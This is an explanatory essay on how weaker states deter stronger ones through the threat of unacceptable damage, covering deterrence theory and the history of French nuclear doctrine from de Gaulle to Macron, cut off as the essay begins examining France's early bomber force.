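# How weaker states deter stronger ones by threatening unacceptable damage

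## The basic calculation and the problem of credibility

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by convincing it that the action would bring it more harm than gain. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. But states that would certainly lose an all-out war have relied on deterrence too. France built nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, and North Korea has built them to deter the United States, though neither arsenal could win such a war. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently asked whether countries that trail in AI could restrain a far more advanced state or company in a similar way.

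A weaker state can deter a stronger one even when everyone knows it would lose an all-out war. The stronger state would be fighting for something, such as territory, a change of government or the end of a rival's weapons program, and that goal has a limited value. If the weaker state can destroy several cities before it loses, the stronger state may win the war and still end up worse off than if it had not fought.

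Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt whoever takes an action, even if the action succeeds. Deterrence by denial means making the action likely to fail, as a well-defended border does. An attacker weighs the prize, multiplied by its chance of getting it, against the punishment, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Denial reduces the attacker's expected gain, and the threat of punishment increases its expected loss. A weaker side can usually manage some denial, but it can't count on it in an all-out fight, so it has to rely mainly on punishment.

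### Weapons that survive an attack

Punishment usually means threatening cities and industry, which strategists call countervalue targeting. Targeting the other side's weapons is called counterforce. In *Perfect Deterrence*, a book that applies game theory to conflict, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) treat the choice between the two as a basic part of any nuclear strategy. A weaker side has little choice, because it has too few weapons to destroy the stronger side's arsenal, though a handful may be enough to destroy its cities. The stronger side has good reason to aim at weapons. A first attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation is called a disarming strike, and weapons that can survive one and still retaliate make up a second-strike force.

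The distinction matters more than the number of weapons. In the 1950s the American journalist Richard Rovere argued that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, calculated that a bomber at a well-sheltered base would have roughly a one in a million chance of surviving an attack by so large an arsenal. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past alert defenses, and the damage they did might be very small compared with what Russia had suffered in earlier wars.

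Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Because the chances multiply, a force with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would succeed only about one time in three. The one in a million figure applies to bombers at known bases. It has little bearing on submarines or mobile missiles, which face the same hurdles but are much harder to find.

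### The calculation

Suppose the stronger side values the prize at V. Retaliation would cost it D, and it puts the probability of retaliation at p. If it is sure of taking the prize, attacking brings a gain of V and an expected loss of p × D, so deterrence holds when

p × D > V

All three numbers are the stronger side's estimates. Well-hidden missiles do not deter the stronger side if it wrongly believes it has found them.

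The probability p has two parts. Let s be the chance that a disarming strike succeeds, so that 1 − s is the chance that the weaker side's forces survive. Let w be the chance that the weaker side would be willing to use them. Then p = (1 − s) × w.

If the prize is worth 10 and retaliation would do 200 in damage, the threat works when p, the probability of retaliation, is above 5 percent. The stronger side could therefore be 94 percent sure of escaping retaliation and still have reason to hold back. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that the weaker side would be willing to retaliate. If it also thinks a disarming strike has a 90 percent chance of success, p is 4 percent and attacking is worthwhile. Lowering the strike's chance of success to 80 percent raises p to 8 percent, which is enough to deter the attack.

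| Situation | s | w | p | Expected loss (p × 200) | Gain from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very effective disarming strike | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 8 | 10 | Deterrence fails |
| Less effective disarming strike | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 16 | 10 | Deterrence holds |
| The same, with a preventive motive worth 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 16 | 20 | Deterrence fails |

The last row adds a preventive motive. The stronger side believes it will be worse off later if it does not act now, perhaps because it expects the weaker side's arsenal to grow. Avoiding that future is worth another 10, so the threshold for p doubles to 10 percent, and a threat that used to be sufficient no longer deters, even though the weaker side's forces and resolve have not changed. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, made the same point about the Soviet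 Union. He compared the value to Soviet leaders of striking with the value of waiting, and noted that setbacks in a limited war, lost allies or uprisings at home could all make waiting look worse.

American policy usually left out what an aggressor stood to gain. In his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) reprinted in part, President Kennedy asked for forces that could survive a first strike and inflict "unacceptable losses" on any aggressor. In a well-known model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, which Zagare and Kilgour use to summarize the classical theory, one state likewise deters another if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict an unacceptable level of casualties. The model assumes that the other state wants to attack, and only the damage it would suffer varies.

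That simplification may do little harm between superpowers, but it hides the weaker side's main advantage. A government might accept terrible losses to avoid destruction but refuse much smaller ones for a modest conquest. Unacceptable damage is therefore more loss than the stronger side would accept for a particular prize. The French general Pierre Gallois based his case for a small national nuclear force on this comparison.

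### Why a rational state might not retaliate

So far w has been just a number. The trouble is that a rational weaker side might have a w of zero.

The problem of credibility appears in a game with two moves. The stronger side decides whether to attack, and if it does, the weaker side decides whether to retaliate or give in. In this example, the weaker side loses 100 by giving in and 1,000 by retaliating, because the stronger side still has most of its arsenal and will strike back. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last move. At that move, the weaker side gives in because it would rather lose 100 than 1,000. The stronger side can foresee this, so it attacks, expecting to gain 10 at no risk. The 200 in damage that the weaker side could do by retaliating does not affect the result.

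A threat's credibility is how likely the stronger side thinks the weaker side is to carry it out. The threat is meant to prevent an attack, so carrying it out after the attack has happened protects nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, saw this as a feature of threats in general. Carrying out a threat tends to harm the threatener or be irrational, which makes the threat somewhat implausible from the start, so the threatener has to find a way to make it plausible enough.

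One way is to remove the second move, either by building a system that retaliates automatically or by giving commanders standing orders to fire if the capital is destroyed. This is usually compared to Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. In principle this raises w to nearly 1, but an automatic system can go off by mistake. Wohlstetter warned that spreading control over weapons widely to help them survive an attack risks accidents and political trouble with allies. Standing orders also leave room to back down, because a surviving leader can cancel them.

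A weaker side can also benefit from doubt about what it wants. The game above assumed that the stronger side knows the weaker side would rather give in than retaliate, but governments rarely know this about each other. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, sorts defenders into types, including "staunch" ones that would rather fight than concede and "submissive" ones that would not. If the stronger side can't tell which type it faces, w is the probability it assigns to facing a staunch defender. With D at 200, V at 10 and forces that are sure to survive, a probability just over 5 percent is enough to deter it.

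This helps most when a state is defending itself. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that some threats are inherently persuasive while others are bound to look like bluffs. Nobody thought Churchill had worked through the calculations before he said the British would fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war over Poland was a policy decision rather than a reflex. Extended deterrence, a threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else, therefore starts with a lower w. But Schelling's example is about fighting invaders. A state would need more than patriotism to destroy an enemy's cities when that enemy could destroy all of the state's own cities.

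### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's best-known answer is that a state can raise the risk of mutual destruction without deciding to bring it about. It might place troops where an invader would have to fight them, or put its nuclear forces on alert during a crisis. Once shooting starts, officers misread signals, communications fail, and neither government fully controls what follows. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

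The earlier numbers show why such a threat is easier to believe. Suppose that resisting an attack would make the stronger side stop, but with a 7 percent risk that the fighting turns into a nuclear exchange first. For the weaker side, that risk amounts to an expected loss of 70, which is less than the 100 it would lose by giving in, so it is rational to resist. For the stronger side, the same risk means an expected loss of 14, which is more than the prize is worth even if it is confident of taking it. The threat would work at any risk between 5 and 10 percent. If the risk were lower, the stronger side would attack anyway, and if it were higher, the weaker side would give in.

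The argument depends heavily on the assumption that resistance might succeed. If the weaker side will lose everything it is defending regardless, an added risk of annihilation only makes its position worse, and the credibility problem returns. This is one reason some ability to slow an attack matters even to a state that relies on punishment. Robert Powell later formalized the problem for a weak nuclear state facing strong conventional forces.

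The chance of escalation is also a matter of degree. A trip wire is a small force whose destruction would probably set off a larger war. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) objected to the idea that a trip wire either works or doesn't. There is a range of probabilities between those extremes. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, models this middle ground with conventional fights that either side may enter deliberately but that can become nuclear by accident.

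Threatening unacceptable damage endangers the state that makes the threat. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a "power-risk tradeoff" in which actions that put pressure on an opponent also make uncontrolled escalation more likely. How much pressure they create depends partly on who leads the opposing state. McDermott argues in *International Security* that leaders differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. A 7 percent risk may make one leader back down but not another.

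### What Perfect Deterrence Theory changes

Many Cold War strategists did not think the problem of rational retaliation was very serious, because the damage, D, was so large. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that the probability of war between nuclear states approaches zero as the costs of war rise. This is reasonable on the simple formula, since an enormous D can make up for a tiny probability of retaliation, p. But no D can make up for a p of zero, and backward induction suggests that p might be zero.

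Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, argues that the classical account never resolved the problem of credibility. Its usual model was Chicken, in which each side prefers winning to peace, peace to giving way, and giving way to war. Peace is unstable in that game because if one side leaves things alone, the other does better by pushing for a win. Classical theorists could explain peace only by supposing that states would irrationally carry out their threats. Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of the field, wrote that the enemy must expect a "vindictive and irrational" response. Zagare objects that this requires the same state to be rational when it faces a threat and irrational when it makes one.

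Perfect Deterrence Theory, which Zagare developed with Marc Kilgour, requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. It also lets preferences vary. A threat is capable if the other side would rather keep the status quo than have the threat carried out. It is credible if the side making it would rather carry it out than concede. Zagare examines these properties in a three-move game. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then either holds firm or backs down.

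If the challenger prefers war to the status quo, the defender's threat is not capable and deterrence always fails, however willing the defender is to fight. If war is the worst outcome for both, deterrence succeeds, even though the defender would rather concede than fight a war. The challenger would back down at the last move, and the defender knows this and would resist, so the challenger never makes the demand. If the challenger would instead rather fight than back down in humiliation, and all other preferences stay the same, deterrence fails because the defender concedes.

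Zagare concludes that a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence, and that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. For a weaker side, this shifts some attention from its own resolve to its opponent's. A stronger side that wants a minor concession may not be ready to press on against resistance. But a state with overwhelming forces often will be, so the encouraging version of the game, in which the challenger would not press on, probably describes fewer of the cases in which weaker states most need protection.

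Zagare also finds a minimum cost of war below which deterrence can't succeed and a maximum beyond which further destruction adds nothing, whereas in the classical account more damage is always better. A very large threat may be harder to believe, and extended deterrence becomes more fragile as the costs of war rise. In the basic formula, then, w may fall as D rises. In the middle row of the table, doubling D to 400 would not help if it halved the weaker side's will to 0.2, because the expected loss would stay at 16. This reasoning favors minimum deterrence, a force large enough to deter and no larger.

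The theory is more consistent than the one it replaces, but it does not predict whether a particular threat will hold. When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, its models always allow an outcome in which nobody challenges the status quo, but they usually allow other outcomes too, including some with all-out war. Stephen Quackenbush tested the theory against historical disputes and found its predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". His review article *Deterrence theory* recommends it as the best basis for further work, though he has also helped to develop the theory, so his assessment is not fully independent.

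### Visible lines and safe restraint

The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the stronger side may avoid a clear attack. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic threats, describes "salami tactics", steps so small that none of them triggers the threatened response. If the stronger side divides a prize worth 10 into ten slices worth 1 each, then with s at 0.8 a will, w, of just over 2.5 percent is enough to protect any one slice. Even this low threshold may not be met, because few governments would risk their cities over a border post, and the stronger side may judge that w has fallen even further than the value of the prize.

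The other problem is that a threat deters only if holding back is safe. Ellsberg calculated the "critical risk", the probability of being struck anyway at which a state becomes indifferent between attacking and waiting:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of attacking) / (value of peace − value of being struck first)

In the middle row of the table, attacking is worth 10 − 16, or −6, to the stronger side. Suppose peace is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −200. The stronger side should then attack if it thinks the chance of the weaker side firing first is greater than 6/200, or 3 percent, even though the threat of retaliation would deter it if it had no fear of being struck first. If a disarming strike had only a 20 percent chance of success, attacking would be worth −54 and this critical risk would rise to 27 percent.

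A weaker side seldom has much to gain by starting a nuclear war, but it may fear losing its weapons and decide to use them while it still can. The stronger side may fear that it will do so. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether two rational players could end up at war because each one's fear increased the other's. Ellsberg gave the example of exposed American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, since a Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground. But they would be useful for striking first, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect an attack and to strike before it came. Weapons that are hard to destroy and add little to a first strike, such as submarines, have the opposite effect.

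The threat of a weaker side therefore depends on six conditions, and a failure in any one of them can be enough to undo it:

1. The weaker side can do enough damage to outweigh what the stronger side would gain.
2. Enough of its means of retaliation would survive a disarming strike and get through to their targets.
3. The stronger side thinks it sufficiently likely that the weaker side would retaliate, or that events would get out of control.
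4. The prize is limited, and so is any preventive motive for taking it now.
5. Both sides can see where the line is and tell when someone has crossed it.
6. A stronger side that holds back can expect not to be hurt anyway.

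## France: the argument for proportional deterrence

France made proportional deterrence its national doctrine for deterring the Soviet Union. *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985) defines proportional deterrence as the idea that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do damage that outweighs what the strong state would gain by conquering it. A small group of officers worked out most of the doctrine between 1958 and 1968, together with Charles de Gaulle, who led France for nearly all of that time.

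### Why France wanted its own bomb

Germany defeated France within weeks in 1940. *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026) traces the French bomb to that defeat, which taught French leaders that alliances could not guarantee the country's survival. De Gaulle had other reasons to doubt alliances. Britain and the United States had signed treaties in 1919 promising to protect France against Germany, but these were no help when war came. In his view, the United States had joined both world wars only once its own interests were at stake. In early 1945 it was ready to abandon Strasbourg, and he had to commit French troops to keep the city. Bruno Tertrais, writing in *Getting MAD* (ed. Sokolski, 2004), adds that de Gaulle did not blame the Americans for this, because he thought every country naturally put its own interests first.

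In 1956 France and Britain retook the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalized it, and the United States and the Soviet Union forced them to withdraw. The next year the Soviet Union showed that its missiles could reach American territory. The United States would now have to risk New York to save a European capital, and de Gaulle doubted that it would take that risk, as Pincé (2024) recounts in *Défense européenne*. At a press conference in January 1963, de Gaulle said that even Americans could not tell whether or how their country would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

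The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that France wanted the bomb mainly for prestige. He points out that France made its most important early decisions before Suez, and that having the bomb did not save Britain from humiliation there. Other European countries relied on the same American guarantee and gave up the nuclear option. Tertrais replies that the decisions made before the end of 1956 did not commit France to an operational force. He adds that Britain then had only about 15 bombs and worked closely with the United States, and that France was the only country once occupied by Germany with the money and technology for a nuclear program.

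Security seems to explain the force that de Gaulle built better than prestige does, but prestige clearly played a part. Pierre Mendès-France, prime minister in 1954, reportedly said that a country without the bomb was nothing in international negotiations. The motive matters because a country can gain prestige just by having a bomb, but to deter an attack, its force must also be able to survive one and reach its targets.

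### The briefing in 1956

On the evening of April 2, 1956, air force colonel Pierre-Marie Gallois carried about 20 kilograms of secret NATO documents into the Hôtel Lapérouse in Paris to brief de Gaulle, who was out of office but expected to return. The documents set out the alliance's strategy of massive retaliation, which Gallois had helped design. Under it, NATO would answer a Soviet invasion with early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. The two men talked until about two in the morning. This account follows Tertrais, but Pincé places the meeting in May.

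Lauris Norstad, the American general who was Gallois's superior at NATO, proposed the briefing because he wanted French politicians to understand the alliance's new strategy. He almost certainly did not want the result, a French nuclear force outside NATO's control. In September 1958, after returning to power, de Gaulle asked Norstad whether there were American nuclear weapons in France and what their targets were. Norstad refused to answer, which made de Gaulle more determined that France should have its own.

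Gallois and three other officers, André Beaufre, Charles Ailleret and Lucien Poirier, later became known as the "four generals of the apocalypse". Ailleret ran France's first nuclear test and then headed the armed forces. Poirier formalized the doctrine at the defense ministry. Beaufre, who was closer to NATO, studied how a French force would affect the wider balance. In *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, Fried credits the four with most of the deeper thinking behind the doctrine and sees de Gaulle as its political champion.

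Tertrais thinks this overrates the strategists, especially Gallois. Gallois's 1960 book, *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*, is often treated as the textbook of French strategy, but only a few lines are about an independent French bomb. De Gaulle himself supplied several of the main ideas. Much of the rest came from British, American and NATO thinking of the 1950s, including massive retaliation, which France kept after its allies had moved away from it.

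### How much damage is enough

The argument began with what French writers called the equalizing power of the atom. Admiral Raoul Castex wrote in October 1945 that weak nations would have atomic bombs too, and that having fewer of them would matter little when each was so powerful. Gallois, who popularized the idea, later described reading this article as an epiphany.

De Gaulle gave the best-known version of the argument at a press conference on July 23, 1964. He said that French megatons would never equal those of the Americans or Russians, but that "a man and a country can only die but once". He concluded that deterrence existed as soon as a country had the means and the resolve to mortally wound an aggressor, and the aggressor was convinced of this.

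De Gaulle had set a lower standard in 1956. According to Gallois, he remarked at the end of their conversation that France need only be able to tear an arm off the aggressor. This would take a much smaller force than inflicting a mortal wound. It also fits proportional deterrence better, because the threat of a limited loss should be enough to protect a limited prize. A force that could destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning state would deter it from almost anything, regardless of what France was worth.

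On either standard, France did not need to match the Soviet arsenal. Deterrence depended on the damage French weapons could do, and since France did not plan to destroy Soviet missiles, it did not have to build more weapons whenever Moscow did. Prime Minister Raymond Barre said in 1977 that the aim was "not parity, but sufficiency". French presidents kept to this principle, at least in words, until recently. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in the number of French warheads since 1992, and Fried notes that the term "strict sufficiency" was missing from official language.

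At first the threatened damage only had to make an attack not worthwhile. Gallois wrote in 1960 that the destruction must at least cancel the benefits the aggressor expected. Raymond Aron, France's leading writer on international politics and later a fierce critic of the doctrine, had already written in 1959 of risks "out of proportion with the benefits". By 1961 Gallois was calling the two "incommensurable", and in 1963 Beaufre wrote that Soviet losses had to be disproportionate to any possible gain. De Gaulle adopted the stronger wording in 1964, and the government repeated the idea in its 1972 White Paper on defense. Tertrais observes that proportionate deterrence had by then become disproportionate deterrence, close to what the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles had said in 1954 about massive retaliation.

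The inequality p × D > V shows why the change made sense. The less believable the threat, the more the damage has to exceed the value of the prize. Damage slightly greater than the prize is enough only if retaliation is certain. If the Soviet Union saw a one in ten chance that France would retaliate successfully, the damage had to be more than ten times the value of the prize.

Planners still needed a figure for how much damage France should be able to inflict. They reasoned that a war with the Soviet Union would put France's existence at stake, so France should be able to destroy the equivalent of itself. In January 1963, de Gaulle told his cabinet that the force would make it possible "to kill as many Russians as there are French", according to Alain Peyrefitte, a minister who published de Gaulle's private remarks. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president from 1974 to 1981, confirmed after leaving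 office that France had sized its forces to be able to strike a population about as large as its own.

Equivalence is easy to explain, but it is based on what France would lose, when deterrence depends on what the Soviet Union would gain. Soviet leaders would probably have valued possessing France less than the lives of some 50 million of their own people, so the standard likely required more damage than was needed to deter them if retaliation was certain. The excess left room for doubt about French resolve, though nobody could say how much.

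### One massive strike

France planned to retaliate all at once. In the early 1960s the United States was moving NATO toward flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces first and using nuclear weapons in stages if necessary. France rejected this strategy, partly because it could not afford the range of forces required and partly because it had no room to retreat. Gallois said that France had "nothing to cede that would not be herself".

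Poirier also argued that a small power's threat deters only if the adversary knows that it will suffer the losses in a single blow and not spread out over time. In a drawn-out nuclear war the weaker side would be at a disadvantage. Suppose it can destroy ten cities and fires at them one at a time, and that after each shot the stronger side has an even chance of destroying whatever is left of the weaker side's force. The weaker side can then expect to destroy about two cities instead of ten. Spacing out the blows would also let the stronger side get used to its losses, or decide after each one that the worst was over.

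The drawback of a single massive strike is that France would have nothing left to bargain with. A country that has destroyed one city can still threaten the next, but after a massive strike the Soviet Union would have little reason to spare French cities. French strategists accepted that an equally massive reply might follow. They also suggested that Moscow might hold back to avoid destroying the country it wanted to take. That may be true while the Soviet government still hopes to take France intact, but it seems much less likely once it has lost its largest cities.

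By the same reasoning, French leaders said that because the country is small, they would treat any nuclear attack on it as an attack on the whole nation and reply massively. From 1971 France kept missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in the southeast. To destroy them, the Soviet Union would have had to use so many warheads that nobody could mistake the attack for a limited one. French writers compared the missiles to a goat tethered to lure wolves. This justification came later, though, as France had built the missiles as a stopgap until its submarines were ready.

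### Whether a small risk is enough

Gallois admitted that the chance of a weak state retaliating massively might be small. His most important claim was that even a small chance would stop an attack because the penalty was so great. He still wanted retaliation to be as automatic as possible. De Gaulle pursued a similar aim by giving the president sole authority to order retaliation, and he used this authority to justify having voters elect the president directly.

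In theory, Gallois was right. In the earlier example, where retaliation does 200 in damage and the prize is worth 10, any probability of retaliation above 5 percent is enough to deter an attack. But his claim depends on three conditions that he could not take for granted.

The first requirement is that French forces survive. If Soviet leaders saw only a 10 percent chance that France would be willing to retaliate, an 80 percent chance of survival would put the probability of retaliation at 8 percent, but a 20 percent chance would put it at only 2 percent. A small chance that France is willing to retaliate can be enough to deter, but is much less likely to be enough if the chance of survival is also small.

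The adversary also has to take small risks seriously. Poirier expressed the doctrine as a law of expected political and strategic gain, in which an aggressor accepts a risk only if it expects substantial benefits. A government that calculates this way will not ignore an 8 percent chance of losing its main cities. But a leader convinced that the French president would give in puts the chance at zero, and threatening greater damage will not change that leader's decision. Gallois's argument is therefore much weaker against an opponent who is wrongly confident than against one who is unsure.

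The last requirement is that the prize be no larger than France. Tertrais writes that there was no conceivable situation in which France would have faced the Soviet Union alone. A Soviet invasion would have been aimed at all of Western Europe. If that prize was worth 40, the probability of French retaliation needed to deter an invasion rises from 5 to 20 percent, so a probability of 8 percent is no longer enough.

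France might still have protected itself. Once Soviet armies had conquered West Germany, they would have gained only France by crossing its border, so the original calculation would have applied again. Gallois preferred this narrow version because he thought a democracy could make such a threat only for an absolutely vital cause. De Gaulle went further in his secret instructions of 1964, which stated that France should consider itself threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. This made geographic sense, but it meant making the threat earlier, when the enemy had more to gain.

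Gallois reasoned that if a small risk of enormous damage could protect France, it could protect other weak countries too, and he became an early supporter of the view that the spread of nuclear weapons might be good. Iraq invited him to Baghdad to lecture. Beaufre, in contrast, was wary of proliferation.

### The danger of being crippled in front of a rival

Even supporters of the doctrine such as Poirier and General Guy Méry, who headed the armed forces in the late 1970s, doubted that it would work if the Soviet Union had only France to consider. But the Soviet Union also had to consider the United States. Gallois argued that if the Soviet Union attacked France, it might lose about thirty cities and many of its ports, and would then be weaker than the United States or China, which would have stayed out of the war. De Gaulle also used this argument. Méry said in 1977 that French weapons could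 do more damage than either superpower could accept, because the damage would leave it at a disadvantage against the other.

According to this imbalance argument, French retaliation threatens a greater loss without any more French weapons, because the Soviet Union has to consider both the direct damage and whatever it would lose by being weak in front of its main rival. The rival does not have to promise to help France, or even like it, as long as it is able to take advantage of that weakness.

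The added loss of position could be large, but in some cases deterrence would require it to exceed the destruction itself. If Western Europe is worth 40 to the attacker and the probability of retaliation is 8 percent, deterrence requires a total loss of more than 500. French weapons would do 200 in damage, so the loss of position would have to be worth more than 300.

The argument also depends on what France would destroy. A strike on cities would reduce the Soviet Union's population and industry, and perhaps its ability to control Eastern Europe, but it would leave most Soviet missiles in place, so the United States still could not safely attack. The argument also requires the United States to stay out of the war, because if it were already fighting and losing its own cities, it would be weakened too. The argument was therefore strongest when France was the only target, which was also the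 least likely kind of war.

Méry's reference to either superpower reflected the Gaullist idea that the French force should be able to strike in all directions, or *tous azimuts*. Fried attributes this idea to Ailleret, who published a well-known article on it in 1967. But Tertrais shows that de Gaulle told military cadets in 1959 that French forces must be able to act anywhere on Earth, and was using the phrase itself by 1962. In private, de Gaulle said that the force could deter an "abusive protector" as well as an aggressor. France never built the intercontinental missiles this would have required, because they cost too much, and the idea faded after de Gaulle left office.

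### Lesser attacks and the final warning

A threat to destroy Soviet cities is hard to believe if Soviet troops have advanced only a few kilometers into France. In 1964 Ailleret published articles calling for early use of nuclear weapons, and de Gaulle's instructions that year provided for immediate retaliation on Soviet soil. In private, however, de Gaulle would not promise to treat a conventional attack like a nuclear one. General Michel Fourquet, then head of the armed forces, said publicly in 1969 that France rejected a choice between "all or nothing".

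France filled the gap with tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use against armies. Poirier wanted them to serve as a test of the enemy's intentions. French troops would fight near the border, forcing the enemy to commit more forces and reveal whether it was probing or launching a full invasion. If it kept coming, a limited nuclear strike would warn it that the next step was an attack on its cities. The 1972 White Paper included this idea. In 1974 France deployed the Pluton, a mobile missile with a range of 120 kilometers, which could reach no farther than West Germany if launched from French soil.

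The generals and politicians disagreed about what the weapons were for. Fourquet wanted them used with the greatest possible military effect, while Poirier wanted a purely political signal. Giscard d'Estaing once compared the weapons to artillery. Jacques Chirac, his prime minister, said in 1975 that using them would show Soviet forces they were about to fight a country and no longer just its army. From 1976 the political purpose became more important, and in 1977 Barre described a "last and solemn" warning before the apocalypse. The warning would be a single strike, which would still have to do significant military damage.

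This final warning remains part of French doctrine. According to Vigilant, President François Mitterrand replaced the concept of tactical weapons with a single, optional warning strike in 1984. Today, France would deliver it with an air-launched missile. While Mitterrand's opponents controlled the government from 1986 to 1988, they proposed warnings that could be varied and staggered in depth. He resisted, arguing that a series of strikes would make war more likely because it would deter less. A second warning would suggest that a third might follow, and France would be back in the gradual exchange it wanted to avoid.

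If an enemy had not believed France would use nuclear weapons, or had not realized it was threatening something vital to France, the warning would correct the mistake while the enemy could still stop. It also gives a French president an option besides surrendering or destroying cities. Because a nuclear strike of any size might set off a larger war, the warning carries some of the uncontrolled risk that Schelling thought made threats believable.

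But if the enemy continues after the warning, France still has to choose between giving in and starting an exchange that would destroy France. An enemy that understands this may treat the warning as a sign that France is reluctant to go further. It may also reply with a nuclear strike of its own.

France added to the uncertainty by refusing to define its "vital interests" precisely. The White Paper called their limit "necessarily vague", as Pincé notes, so that an enemy could not safely operate just short of it. This vagueness makes small advances risky, but it also means that an enemy may cross a line it did not know was there. The final warning is partly a remedy for that problem.

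### McNamara and Aron against the small force

The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, attacked small independent nuclear forces in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962. *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962) proposed that in a nuclear war the allies aim at the enemy's military forces and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy its cities. The enemy would then have a strong incentive to spare allied cities. The plan required a single command, because one ally firing at Soviet cities on its own would ruin it for everyone.

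McNamara argued that for the owner of a small nuclear force, attacking a superpower's cities would be "tantamount to suicide", while attacking military targets would make almost no difference to the war. An enemy could therefore doubt the owner's willingness to retaliate, and the force would fail to deter. If the enemy came to think that independent use was likely, the force would be "inviting a pre-emptive first strike", because the stronger side would have a reason to destroy it before it could be used.

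French strategists had two main answers to the charge that nuclear retaliation would be suicide for France. First, they said Americans were judging by their own situation. The United States might lose a war in Europe and survive, but France would be fighting for its existence and had much less to lose by retaliating. Second, they said the charge applied even more strongly to the American guarantee. De Gaulle asked whether anyone could imagine an American president condemning tens of millions of Americans to death to honor a treaty. Gallois went further and claimed that nuclear weapons had made alliances obsolete.

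The second answer works against McNamara, who wanted France to rely on a threat that was arguably less rational than its own, but it does not show that the French threat was rational. The first answer helps more. In the earlier example, the weaker side lost 100 by giving in and 1,000 by retaliating. If France would lose 800 by giving in, the choice is much closer, and an enemy has more reason to fear that anger or a misjudgment will lead France to retaliate. But giving in is still the better option. France had been defeated and occupied in 1940 and was free again four years later, with de Gaulle at its head. It therefore knew that occupation could end, whereas the effects of a Soviet nuclear attack might be permanent.

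French governments also refused to build large numbers of fallout shelters, partly because they could not easily afford them. They argued too that shelters would suggest to the enemy that France did not trust its own deterrent. Going without shelters made retaliation even more suicidal, but the governments accepted this in order to appear certain that they would never need to retaliate.

Gallois replied to McNamara within months in an article about his "sophisms", arguing that aiming at weapons was futile because an enemy could move them or launch them before the attack arrived. This was a poor defense of the first French force, which went on alert in 1964 and consisted of bombers at known bases. McNamara's objection was sound for most of that force's first eight years. A submarine was a better answer to the danger of a disarming strike. France began working on one in 1960, and its first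 patrol, in 1972, largely removed the incentive that McNamara had described.

Despite his quarrel with Gallois, Aron saw some value in a French bomb. He thought it would provide insurance against an unpredictable future and make the United States share technology and discuss strategy seriously, and that it might one day lead to a European force. But he rejected the claim that it could protect France by itself, arguing that a small force was vulnerable and could not do enough damage to be credible. He opposed de Gaulle's decision to leave NATO's integrated command, and he came to describe the theories of Gallois, once a close friend, as "logical delirium".

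Beaufre gave the most persuasive French reply, and it conceded much of Aron's point. He thought the French force was credible only as part of the larger confrontation between the Soviet Union and the Western alliance, where it added an uncertainty the American arsenal could not create alone. Soviet leaders might be able to count on a cautious American president, but they also had to consider what a French president might do, and France would be in danger much sooner. Beaufre told an audience in 1968 that by confusing the American game, the French force restored some of the credibility it had been missing. On this view France needed only to make an already dangerous war somewhat less predictable, which was easier for a small force than deterring the Soviet Union alone.

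## France and Britain: whether the forces could do what was threatened

French leaders never settled on one figure for the damage they meant to threaten. Tertrais collected de Gaulle's private statements on the subject. In 1961 de Gaulle spoke of being able to destroy 20 Soviet cities by the following year and told planners to aim at cutting Soviet economic activity by about half. In 1962 he said that France would soon be able to kill 20 million people, and in 1963 he spoke of 40 to 50 million by 1971. The planners seem to have worked with a list of 20 to 40 cities, headed by Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Odessa.

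The French force meant to carry out the threat went on alert in 1964. By 1966 it had 36 Mirage IV bombers, each carrying a single bomb, and France had no other strategic nuclear weapons until 1971.

### What the first bombers could reach

In *Unfit for purpose*, Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe checked the French nuclear force of 1956 to 1974 against its stated aims. Pelopidas studies nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, and Philippe is a Princeton scientist who used to work as a nuclear weapons safety engineer. They combined French, British, American and some Soviet documents with their own technical calculations.

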